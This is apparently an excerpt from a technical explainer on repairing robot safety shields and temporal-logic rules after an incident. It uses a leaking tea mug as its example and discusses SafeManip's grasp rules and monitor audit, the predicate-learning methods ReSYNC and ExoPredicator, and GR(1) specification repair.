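Exact matches are rare in practice because a 30-second delivery at 20 labels per second produces 600 labels, and no two deliveries take exactly the same time. If the rule is an invariant, the designers can compare single labels, and one harmless moment labeled {holding, near, hot} is enough for a match. If the rules contain neither "next" nor a clock, they do not depend on how long a label lasts, so the designers can delete consecutive repeats before comparing. The delivery's 600 labels then reduce to the sequence {hot},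 {holding, hot}, {holding, near, hot}.

The vocabulary may be insufficient even if no match is found. A rule could always ban the incident's exact sequence, but it would catch only an exact repeat.

The designers also have to count a run as harmless only if the danger was absent. If they went by whether anyone got hurt, they would count a delivery with a loose lid that happened not to leak as harmless, and then look for a predicate that separates two equally dangerous runs.

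### From the incident to a new shield

Once the test has shown that a proposition is missing, the repair has five steps:

1. Find a predicate whose value differs between the incident and the harmless runs with the same labels.
2. Rewrite the rule with the new proposition.
3. Recompute the labels of old logs and run the new automaton on them. It has to flag the incident. If it also flags other runs, check whether they are false alarms or dangers that nobody noticed.
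4. Add the proposition to the shield's model and solve the game again.
5. Check that the shield still permits an action in every state the robot can reach, and that the robot can still do its tasks.

Step 3 requires logs of the raw sensor data. If the robot stored only its labels, nobody can work out afterwards whether a new proposition was true.

For the leaking mug, the new proposition could be *lid_loose*. The lid can then be off, loose or tight, so the model grows from 5,000 states to 7,500. The new rule, "always not (holding and near and hot and (lid_off or lid_loose))", forbids 338 states.

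Solving the game again changes the robot's behavior more than the rule suggests. Previously, the arm could protect an approaching person by fitting the lid in one step. Once the model allows for the lid going on loose, this is no longer safe when the person is two cells away, so the robot has to set the mug down or back off. It can still deliver hot tea if it fits the lid while the person is at least three cells away and checks that the lid is tight before coming closer. If no sensor can tell a loose lid from a tight one, the cautious choice is to treat every lid as loose, which means the robot can bring people only cold drinks.

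### How SafeManip revised its rule about stable grasps

The benchmark SafeManip, which supplied the catalogue of food and kitchen properties, shows such a revision in detail. Huang and colleagues summarise its rules in ten readable templates, but the monitors run a set of 20 rules that are more elaborate and use 52 propositions. The team explains that most of the templates, taken literally, would give wrong results on real recordings. Some of the changes were made because recordings end, and others because the team found measurement errors in audits.

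One template requires that whenever the robot grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until the robot releases the object. It goes wrong in three situations, each with a different cause:

- A recording ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly. The operator "until" requires a release at some point, so the automaton reports a violation. The rule is wrong, and "weak until" corrects it without a new proposition.
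- The object slips out of the closing gripper and lands on something. The original signals register this as a release, so the rule is satisfied. A slip and a deliberate release have the same label, so a proposition is missing.
- The contact reading drops out for a single frame although the object never leaves the gripper. This also looks like a release, but the cause is a wrong reading.

The revised rules use these propositions, where a frame lasts 0.05 seconds:

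| Proposition | True when |
|---|---|
| *object_grasped_raw* | at least two finger parts touch the object and the fingers are closed far enough |
| *object_grasped* | the same, except that it changes only after a new reading has held for five frames |
| *object_sync* | since the previous frame, the object has shifted by less than 3 cm and turned by less than 17 degrees relative to the gripper |
| *object_dropped* | *object_grasped* has just become false, for whatever reason |
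| *object_released* | the same, and either the gripper is opening or something already supports the object |
| *object_left_gripper* | a box drawn around the object no longer overlaps the gripper's box |

Two rules replace the template:

1. Whenever *object_grasped* is true, *object_sync* holds weak until *object_grasped_raw* is false.
2. Whenever *object_dropped* is true, either *object_released* is true, or *object_left_gripper* stays false until *object_grasped* is true again.

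The first rule checks that the object stays in place in the gripper and accepts a recording that ends while the object is still held. The second checks whether the hold ended deliberately. A bottle that slips out in mid-air breaks the second rule because the gripper is not opening and nothing supports the bottle. The last part of that rule allows for brief dropouts in the contact reading.

Each rule also has a recovery condition, because an automaton that never leaves its violation state would miss a second drop in the same run. SafeManip records the violation, waits until the recovery condition is met and then resets the automaton to its start state.

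The new propositions still merge some dangerous cases with harmless ones. Because *object_sync* looks back only one frame, it stays true even if an object slides through the fingers at almost 0.6 metres per second or tips by 90 degrees within one second. A glass that slips out 10 cm above a counter lands after about 0.14 seconds, before the five-frame delay allows *object_dropped* to become true. By the time the delay ends, the counter supports the glass, so the slip would count as a release under these definitions. Another rule requires the glass to come to rest within five seconds, but a glass that lands upright satisfies it.

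### What the SafeManip audit shows about false alarms and misses

Huang and colleagues tested their monitors on demonstrations in which people steered robots in two simulators. The monitors flagged 0.73% of rule instances in one simulator and 0.10% in the other, compared with 6.6% and 0.8% when robot models acted on their own. A human reviewer examined all 81 flagged instances and 19 unflagged ones, and confirmed the monitors' results for all 100.

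This is good evidence that the monitors raise few false alarms, because the reviewer checked every alarm in the demonstrations instead of a sample. However, the reviewer saw the monitor's verdict while judging, which may have encouraged agreement. The false-alarm rate could also be higher in the robots' own runs, which are less smooth than the demonstrations.

The audit provides much weaker evidence about missed dangers. Even if 15% of the unflagged instances contained a violation, a random sample of 19 would include no violations about one time in 20. The team's test of its thresholds covered 6,680 instances, and 15% of those would be about 1,000 missed violations. The reviewer also judged only whether the existing rules held. If no rule covers a danger, there is no instance to review, so an audit of this kind would not have found the loose lid.

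The team varied seven of the thresholds one at a time and compared the results with the 100 confirmed verdicts. Varying six of them changed no verdicts. The seventh sets how long a forbidden contact may last before the monitor reports it, normally 20 frames, or one second. Doubling this limit to two seconds reduced agreement with the reviewer to 75%.

Agreement stayed at 100% for shorter tolerances, but this does not show that contacts of less than a second are harmless. The audit covered only violations that the one-second setting had flagged, and a stricter setting flags those too. The monitor ignores shorter contacts by design and does not measure force, so a robot can strike a glass hard for half a second without breaking this rule.

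Huang and colleagues report that they chose the five-frame delay because their data had a clear gap, with noise lasting one or two frames and real periods of stability at least seven. Contact durations had no such gap, so the team set the tolerance at the 90th percentile of the durations it measured. A designer who revises a threshold after an incident should likewise check whether the measurements fall into two groups and, if they do, set the threshold between them. Otherwise, the designer has to decide how many missed dangers to accept in return for fewer false alarms.

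### Learning a predicate from a failed attempt

In SafeManip, people wrote the new propositions. Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Recover, Discover, Plan*, have the robot learn them from its own failures. Their method, ReSYNC, begins with a few skills and predicates that are sufficient for simple tasks. In one example, the robot has to fetch a hammer and fails because the hammer is in a closed drawer. ReSYNC then works as follows:

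1. Create more failures of the same kind in the simulator by changing the positions of the objects.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find a recovery skill, here pulling the drawer open, that leads to a state from which the planner can complete the task.
3. Try the new skill in scenes with other objects, and record the results.
4. Learn predicates that determine when each skill works, and add them to the conditions that the planner checks.

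Step 3 keeps the robot from drawing too narrow a conclusion. After runs with the hammer alone, *IsOpen* and *HammerInOpenDrawer* explain every success equally well. The simulator therefore also creates scenes in which the drawer is open but the hammer is not in it, so only *IsOpen* is true of the two propositions. From these scenes, the robot can learn that it has to open the drawer before putting something else inside.

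Li and colleagues tested the method without this step in a simulated task of moving cargo across icy and muddy patches. The robot succeeded in 44% of new tasks when it learned predicates only from the original recoveries, compared with 76% when it used the full method. Both versions learned from the same number of runs. A robot that only reacted to failures, without learning any predicates, solved none of the new tasks.

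Old propositions also need checking after a repair. When the robot learns to push a block out of the way, it may also nudge a nearby drawer into positions it has not seen before, which the program behind *IsOpen* can misclassify. ReSYNC therefore retrains the existing predicates before it adds new ones. In a block-stacking test, leaving out the retraining lowered success on new tasks from 84% to 47%.

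The team also used a physical arm to insert Lego blocks into a tower. One block was stuck in the corner of a box, and the predicates the robot had learned from simulated positions allowed it to move the block before trying to insert it.

In *EXOPREDICATOR* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the failures come from changes that continue without the robot, such as water filling a jug. The robot starts with basic predicates and one or two demonstrations, then plans, acts and learns from what went wrong. A language model generates candidate predicates as short programs. The method also learns processes, each with a condition, an effect and a typical delay. It selects the predicates and processes that best explain the recorded runs, favoring simpler explanations.

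ExoPredicator solved nearly all test tasks in three of five simulated environments and over 80% in the other two. In one environment, the robot has to fill jugs from a tap and boil the water without spilling any. When the tap is on, water spills if there is no jug under it or if the jug is full. The robot learned that a missing jug causes a spill, but not that a full one does.

This may be because the method looks for one process for each kind of change, and a process has a single list of conditions that must all be true. Such a list cannot express "no jug or a full jug" unless one predicate already combines the two. A person who repairs a safety rule after a single spill can make the same mistake, because the incident shows only one way water can spill.

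Both projects report how often the robot completed its tasks, but neither reports dangerous events separately. The completion results reflect some dangers, because a spill counts against the robot in the boiling task and ReSYNC can treat a collision in the simulator as a failure. But as with VisualPredicator and SkillWrapper, a completed delivery of tea under a loose lid would count as a success unless somebody labelled it dangerous.

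### Repairing rules without adding propositions

Some repair methods, such as LogicGuard, change the rules but not the vocabulary. LogicGuard adds rules and also deletes any rule that the robot has tried to break too often. Deleting such rules may be sensible when they are about wasted effort, but it would be dangerous for safety rules.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair rules while the robot is in use. GR(1), or generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a fragment of temporal logic whose specifications have the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, then the system meets its guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees can both include conditions on the starting state, rules about single steps such as "always (if p, then next q)", and goals that must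 come true again and again. These restrictions let a program build a controller in polynomial time, whereas full linear temporal logic can require doubly exponential time.

The repair runs in a loop with the shield:

1. A checker compares every step with the assumptions. If the environment breaks one, the system pauses.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
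3. A second program checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If so, it builds a new shield.
4. If not, it finds a strategy by which the environment can force a failure. The learning program then weakens the guarantees until that strategy no longer breaks them, and repeats this if necessary.

In one test, a mine pump has to run after the water gets high and stay off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no setting of the pump satisfies both guarantees. The repair removes the assumption and changes the first guarantee to "always (if high water and no methane, then next pump)".

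An engineer has to judge which guarantee to weaken when two conflict. Georgescu and colleagues weakened the rule about water because they considered pumping in methane highly dangerous, although letting the pump run in methane would also have resolved the conflict.

After the assumption failed, a learning agent with the adaptive shield met the repaired guarantees in every test run. An agent whose shield still tried to enforce both original guarantees didn't meet the repaired ones in any run. However, the repaired guarantees don't require any pumping while methane is present, so if the methane stayed for a long time, the mine could flood and the run would still count as a success.

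The other test uses the arcade game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. In the first model, oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it begins to fall by two. After the repair, the shield allows for the faster rate and drops the goals of reaching divers at two of the depths. The submarine never ran out of oxygen with this shield, while a shield based on the old rate failed in every test run. The repair needed the proposition *faster_rate*, which was already in the vocabulary.

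This kind of repair would not have helped with the leaking mug. The delivery broke none of the model's assumptions, so the checker would not have started a repair. The method also only weakens assumptions and guarantees. Weaker assumptions can make the shield block more actions, as in Seaquest, but the repaired guarantees never forbid anything the old ones allowed. After an accident that the rules permitted, the designers need a stricter rule, and often a new proposition to write it with.

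### Acting on one incident or waiting for more

A single incident usually has several possible explanations. The mug's lid was loose, but the mug may also have been too full, and the arm may have tilted it. Any of these conditions could distinguish the incident from the harmless deliveries.

If a program generates the candidate predicates, coincidences become a problem too. Suppose 1,000 of them have nothing to do with leaks, and each is true in a random 1% of deliveries. About ten will be true in the incident, and about four of those will be false in all of 100 harmless deliveries, so each of the four will separate the incident perfectly. A second incident would probably eliminate all four, because the expected number that are also true in it is 0.04.

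Waiting for that second incident means accepting another scald. If the mug leaks in one in 2,000 deliveries and the robot makes 20 a day, the wait would average 100 days. More logs of harmless deliveries are better evidence. With 1,000 harmless deliveries instead of 100, hardly any irrelevant candidates would remain. But no number of harmless logs can rule out a predicate that is true only of the incident, such as one specifying its date.

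The designers can also test the explanations directly with nobody near the robot. A loose lid, an overfull mug and a tilted mug give eight combinations, so 20 trials of each take 160 deliveries. The trials could reveal a second cause, such as an overfull mug leaking when tilted even if the lid is tight. ReSYNC's extra scenes with an open drawer serve the same purpose, but ReSYNC needs a simulator that it can reset any number of times. For a leaking lid, the simulator would have to model the seal, and a designer who had thought to model the seal might have included *lid_loose* from the start.

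There is little evidence on how such repairs work in practice. SafeManip, ReSYNC, ExoPredicator and the GR(1) repairs all relied on simulated runs, and none reports changing a safety vocabulary after an accident with a physical robot.

In the meantime, the designers can ban all hot drinks near people. This rule needs only *holding*, *near* and *hot*, so they can introduce it on the day of the accident, without a new sensor. It also blocks safe deliveries of tea under a tight lid, but people will notice that the robot no longer brings them tea. If the designers banned only the mug that leaked, the robot would seem to work normally until another mug leaked. Starting with the broad ban therefore makes sense, and the designers can narrow it once the trials have shown which lids are safe. The same approach would be wrong for the pump in the mine, because leaving it off could flood the mine.
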